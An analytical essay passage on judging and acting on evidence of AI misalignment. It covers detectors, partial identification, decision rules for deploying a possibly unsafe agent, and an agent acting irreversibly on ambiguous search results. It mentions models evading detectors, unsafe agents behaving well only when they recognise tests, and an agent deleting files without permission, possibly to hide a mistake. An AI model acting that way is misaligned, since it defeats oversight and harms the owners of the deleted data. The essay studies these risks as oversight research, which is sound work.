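An investigator who finds suspicious activity inside a model may also have to convince a company to stop using it. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack, argues in Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* that internal evidence alone is unlikely to persuade a company. Suppose a detector trained on a model's internals indicates that a proposed action would have terrible consequences, but no human can understand how, even after an explanation. Greenblatt doubts that decision-makers would make a large sacrifice because of the detector's result, even if theory and experiments strongly supported its reliability.

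Greenblatt sees other uses for internal evidence. It can lead investigators to an input on which the model does something obviously bad, and it can support one interpretation of a bad action over another. Developers can also use a detector to compare ways of preventing misalignment. A reader objected that training against a detector might teach the model to evade it. Greenblatt partly allows for this, since he says the value of such training depends on how robust the detector is.

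Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* puts more weight on internals. It argues that behaviour becomes a less reliable sign of motives as models get better at recognising tests, and that most behavioural research shows only that a model can act in a certain way. Palisade therefore wants researchers to combine behavioural experiments with reasoning text and internals, although it expects this to need tools that do not yet exist. One response to Greenblatt's post was that interpretability researchers should take it as a challenge to explain their findings better.

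Greenblatt's claim is mainly about what will persuade people, and Palisade's is about what will reveal the truth, so both could be right. People act on technical evidence they can't check, such as a DNA match, but only after the method has a long record of being right in cases with known answers. Detectors of hidden motives have no such record, and testing them on planted objectives is one of the few ways to start building one.

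Until then, turning an internal finding into a behavioural one seems safer, but Greenblatt also points out that someone who searches hard enough may be able to find an input that makes any model look misaligned. Running an equally intensive search on a model that nobody suspects would show how much of the result is due to the search.

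## Deciding and reporting when the candidates cannot be separated

Sometimes nobody can run a separating experiment, or nobody can run one before a decision is due. The investigator can still report which answers are consistent with the record, and decision-makers can choose an action without first settling on one answer.

### Reporting a range

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) defines the *identification region* of a quantity as all the values that could have produced the observed distribution of data. In partial identification, an investigator reports this range, which consists of the values the quantity takes across the equivalence class.

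Suppose a company wants to know how often its AI agent had permission for the files it deleted. The log lists 1,000 deletions. It records that the agent had permission in 760 cases and did not in 40, and the permission entry is missing in the other 200. The agent therefore had permission for between 76 percent of the deletions, if it had permission in none of those 200 cases, and 96 percent, if it had permission in all of them. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, calls this kind of analysis "agnostic" because it assumes nothing about why entries are missing. The width of the range equals the share of missing entries, so a longer log with the same share missing would not narrow it.

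An analyst who wants a single figure could assume that the data are *missing at random*, meaning that the missing entries resemble the others, which gives 95 percent. Manski thinks this assumption is rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments. If the entries here were missing because the agent had never asked, the assumption would be badly wrong and the true share would be 76 percent.

An assumption can narrow the range of possible answers without reducing it to a single figure. In one of Manski's examples, the data on three doctors' patients show that the probability of survival is between 0.4 and 0.7 for the first doctor's patients, 0.2 and 0.6 for the second's, and 0.5 and 1 for the third's. If the probability is the same for all three groups, it must be between 0.5 and 0.6. The company could combine logs from three departments this way if it were willing to assume that its agent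 behaves the same in all of them. However, stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the "law of decreasing credibility".

Some researchers find such ranges too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran came to that view about a cautious treatment of missing survey answers that he and two colleagues had proposed in 1954. Manski answers that researchers with a wide range should accept that they cannot draw as strong a conclusion as they would like. Even a wide range can settle some questions. Whatever the missing entries would have shown, the agent had permission for most of its deletions but made at least 40 without it. If the company forbids any deletion without permission, it already knows that the agent broke the rule.

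### Three rules for acting on what remains

Now suppose the company has to decide how widely to use an agent after a trial. The log of the trial fits a safe agent. It fits equally well an agent that behaves safely in every situation that arose in the trial and does serious damage in some others. The company gives the unsafe agent a prior probability of 5 percent, perhaps based on how often training produces such agents. It values its options as follows:

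| Option | Value if safe | Value if unsafe | Expected value | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full deployment | 10 | −100 | 4.5 | −100 | 104 |
| Restricted use | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Switching it off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Restricted use is better than switching the agent off whichever agent the company has, so the company can rule out switching off without estimating any probabilities. In decision theory, restricted use is said to *dominate* switching off. Neither of the two remaining options dominates the other, so the company needs a rule for choosing between them.

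One rule is to maximise expected value. Full deployment is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 on average, slightly more than restricted use. Supporters of this rule can cite a result described in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), that anyone whose choices satisfy a set of reasonable axioms must act as though maximising expected utility under some set of probabilities.

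The axioms don't determine those probabilities, but the decision depends on them. If p is the probability of the unsafe agent, full deployment is worth 10 − 110p, which falls below 4 once p exceeds 6/110, or about 5.5 percent. One manager who starts at 5 percent and another who starts at 6 will therefore reach opposite decisions. They can't use the log to settle their disagreement, because it is equally probable under both candidates. Unless the company can defend its prior to within half a percentage point, the small advantage of full deployment is a poor reason to choose it.

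The *maximin* rule chooses the option with the best worst case, so it needs no priors. Here it selects restricted use, which guarantees 4. That guarantee is attractive if the company could not recover from a loss of 100. But the rule would make the same choice even if the chance of an unsafe agent were one in a billion. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) calls maximin "ultra-pessimistic" and shows that it typically keeps the status quo regardless of the data.

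*Minimax regret* also works without a prior. An option's regret is the difference between what it yields and what the best option would have yielded, given the agent the company actually has. If the agent is safe, restricted use yields 4 and full deployment would have yielded 10, so restricted use has a regret of 6. If the agent is unsafe, full deployment yields −100 and restricted use would have yielded 4, so full deployment has a regret of 104. The rule chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is again restricted use. Manski favours this rule for choosing medical treatments because it takes account of how bad each mistake would be, whereas the usual statistical tests fix the probability of one kind of error at 5 percent, whatever is at stake.

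The main objection to minimax regret is that the choice between two options can depend on whether a third is available, even if nobody would choose the third. Suppose the company can buy a perfect test for 4. It would fully deploy an agent that passed and restrict one that failed, so the test option is worth 6 if the agent is safe and 0 if it is not. The largest regret is 4 for the test and 6 for restricted use, so the company buys the test. Then a law prohibits full deployment without a test, an option the company had already rejected. If the agent is safe, the best available option is now worth 6 instead of 10, so the largest regret of restricted use falls to 2. The test's largest regret is still 4, so the company now chooses restricted use.

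According to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, critics have known of this weakness since 1951. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) notes that a rule closely related to maximin never reverses its ranking in this way. Defenders of minimax regret can answer that a shortfall must be measured against what was possible, so it should change when the possibilities do. The economist Jörg Stoye has also given eight axioms that lead to minimax regret, so critics cannot prefer a rival rule on the grounds that only the rival has axioms.

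All three rules cover only the candidates on the company's list. An unlisted agent that could do damage even in restricted use would lower that option's worst case below 4. Manski also concedes that when no option dominates the rest, we can call a choice reasonable but not optimal.

### What a test is worth

A perfect test would let the company fully deploy a safe agent and restrict an unsafe one. Before its cost, this is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 4 = 9.7. At a cost of 1 the expected value is 8.7, and the company should be willing to pay up to 9.7 − 4.5 = 5.2. The table shows what happens to the expected values if the prior changes:

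| Prior on the unsafe agent | Full deployment | Restricted use | Test costing 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.9 | 4 | 8.94 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 4 | 8.7 |
| 10% | −1 | 4 | 8.4 |
| 50% | −45 | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | −89 | 4 | 3.6 |

The test is the best option for any prior between about 1 and 83 percent, so the two managers who disagreed about deployment should agree to buy it. A manager using minimax regret would also buy the test at any price below 6. A manager using maximin would refuse it even at a price of 1, because its worst case is 3 and restricted use guarantees 4.

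Real tests miss some unsafe agents. If this one never fails a safe agent but catches an unsafe one only 80 percent of the time, it is worth 0.8 × 5.2, or about 4.2. At a price of 1, it is worth buying on average if it catches at least a fifth of unsafe agents. Under minimax regret, it is worth buying at that price only if it catches about 95 percent. If unsafe agents can recognise the test and behave well in it, it catches none of them and is worth nothing under either rule.

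The company might also deploy the agent fully in some jobs and restrict it in the rest, which Manski calls diversification. The expected value of this mixture is an average of the two options' values, so it can't exceed that of the better option, but the mixture is preferable under minimax regret. With full deployment in 5.5 percent of jobs, the regret is about 5.7 whichever agent the company has, slightly less than the maximum regret of 6 from restricting it everywhere. This calculation assumes that damage is proportional to the number of jobs, which is false if the agent could do something irreversible in a single job.

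*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies another way to limit an AI's influence. A doctor knows that a quarter of patients need a treatment but not which ones, and asks an AI that may be trying to help or harm. Treating a patient gains 1 if they need it and loses 1 if they don't, so without advice it is best to treat nobody. Suppose the doctor tells the AI only whether each patient belongs to a certain 1 percent of the population. A harmful AI can then get at most that 1 percent wrongly treated. It can't claim that most of the other 99 percent need treatment, because the doctor knows the overall rate. The doctor's average payoff per patient is between −0.01 and 0.01. If the information singles out 25 percent of patients instead, the range is −0.25 to 0.25. In this case the potential gain and loss grow together, so how much to tell the AI depends on how much the doctor trusts it.

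### When an AI agent reads the record

AI agents face the same problem when they act on records. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. The agent searches by name, but the search returns only the first match, so it would return one reservation whether there is one Sophia Silva or two.

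Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything an agent is allowed to look up has the same distribution in two worlds, the agent is equally likely in both to act before asking its first question. Such worlds are record twins for the agent. Telling it to be more careful cannot make it act less often only in the world with two reservations, because any reduction must be the same in both worlds.

The requirement that the agent ask comes from a standard that Zhao and colleagues propose separately, not from the theorem. The standard allows an agent to act only if it has seen that each assumption behind the request holds, if the user has confirmed the assumption or authorised the action anyway, or if the agent tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. An agent that is about to cancel a flight irreversibly and cannot check whether there is a second reservation therefore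 has to ask.

They tested this with 16 tasks in which the action was permanent. They ran 36 earlier models and three of the newest, with 80 runs per model for each kind of search. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model acted:

| Matching records | What the search returned | 36 earlier models | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | That record | 80 | 100 | 96 | 98 |
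| Two | The first record | 79 | 100 | 93 | 96 |
| Two | The first record and a note that there may be more | 79 | 3 | 14 | 9 |
| Two | One record and a count of two | 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | Both records | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows are almost the same, as expected from the theorem. The newest models were careful only when something in the result suggested a second record. With the note, they held back just as often when there was only one record, acting in 4, 13 and 6 percent of runs. This also fits the theorem, since the note is the same in both worlds. The count and the full list differ between the worlds, but most of the earlier models still acted in more than half of their runs with the count, so their problem was how they used the evidence rather than a lack of it.

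Zhao and colleagues also modified tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark for agents, by adding a second customer with the same name and postcode as the person asking. When the search returned the wrong customer first, 13 earlier models changed that customer's account in 23 percent of 1,131 conversations. Two of the newest models, which ran fewer tasks, did so in about one in five conversations.

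The researchers then replaced the search with one that returned an account only if the user gave the right street. With users who knew their street, the models never changed the wrong account, which the design guarantees if users are truthful. The models completed 66.5 percent of tasks, compared with 66.0 percent when there was no second customer, so asking a separating question can leave the completion rate almost unchanged. The researchers created the second customer themselves, so the experiment does not show how often such mix-ups happen.

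Their standard requires the agent to ask however unlikely a second record is, while an expected-value rule would sometimes let it act without asking. If one name in 1,000 has a second reservation, the agent picks the wrong one in half of those cases, and the loss is 500 for a wrong cancellation and 1 for a question, then acting without asking loses an average of 0.25, less than asking would. Under the standard, the agent would ask an average of 2,000 questions to prevent one wrong cancellation. But to apply the expected-value rule, the agent needs to know how common shared names are, which it cannot learn from the search, and the loss may fall on a customer who never agreed to the risk. Most of the conflict would disappear if the search returned the number of matching reservations, because the agent would need to ask only when there was more than one.

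### Wording a finding

People often read only the conclusion of an investigator's report, so the investigator has to state its limits there. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that anyone making a claim about an AI system should state the level at which the evidence was collected. They describe two hospitals that use the same model. One passes doctors' questions straight to it, while the other makes it ask about the patient's history, medication and allergies before it recommends anything. Tests of the model alone cannot show how the two systems differ. An investigator who ran only those tests should therefore write something like "the model gave safe answers to these prompts, without tools or follow-up questions" instead of "the model is safe".

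An investigator also cannot assume that a safeguard works equally well with every model. In an experiment with 180 transcripts, Vishwarupe and colleagues added instructions meant to make models help users check their answers. The instructions raised one model's score to the maximum and had no measurable effect on another's.

Consider again the AI agent that deleted a folder of customer files. An investigator who has only its tool calls and their results writes, "The logs show that the model meant no harm." A finding that the log can support has six parts:

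| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Question | Did the agent delete the files to hide a mistake it had made in them? |
| Record | All tool calls and results from the session, but no reasoning text or saved memory |
| Candidates | The agent wanted to hide a mistake, wanted to free disk space, or relied on a saved note that listed the folder as junk |
| Assumptions | The log contains every tool call, and nobody altered it |
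| What holds for every candidate | The agent deleted the folder without asking and did not look for a backup |
| What would separate the candidates | Rerunning fresh copies of the agent without the mistake, with ample disk space, or without the note |

The investigator could write, "The agent deleted the folder without asking, and the log fits an attempt to hide a mistake as well as it fits two innocent explanations."

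"We found no evidence that the model meant harm" would be true but misleading, because this log would contain no such evidence even if the model had meant harm. The investigator should say whether a harmful motive would have left a different log.

A finding that includes a probability should give the prior and the effect of the log separately. For the deployment decision, the investigator could write that the company put the chance of an unsafe agent at 5 percent before the trial, that the log did not change the odds between the two candidates, and that restricted use is better than untested full deployment if that chance is above 5.5 percent. A reader with a different prior can then see which option follows from it.
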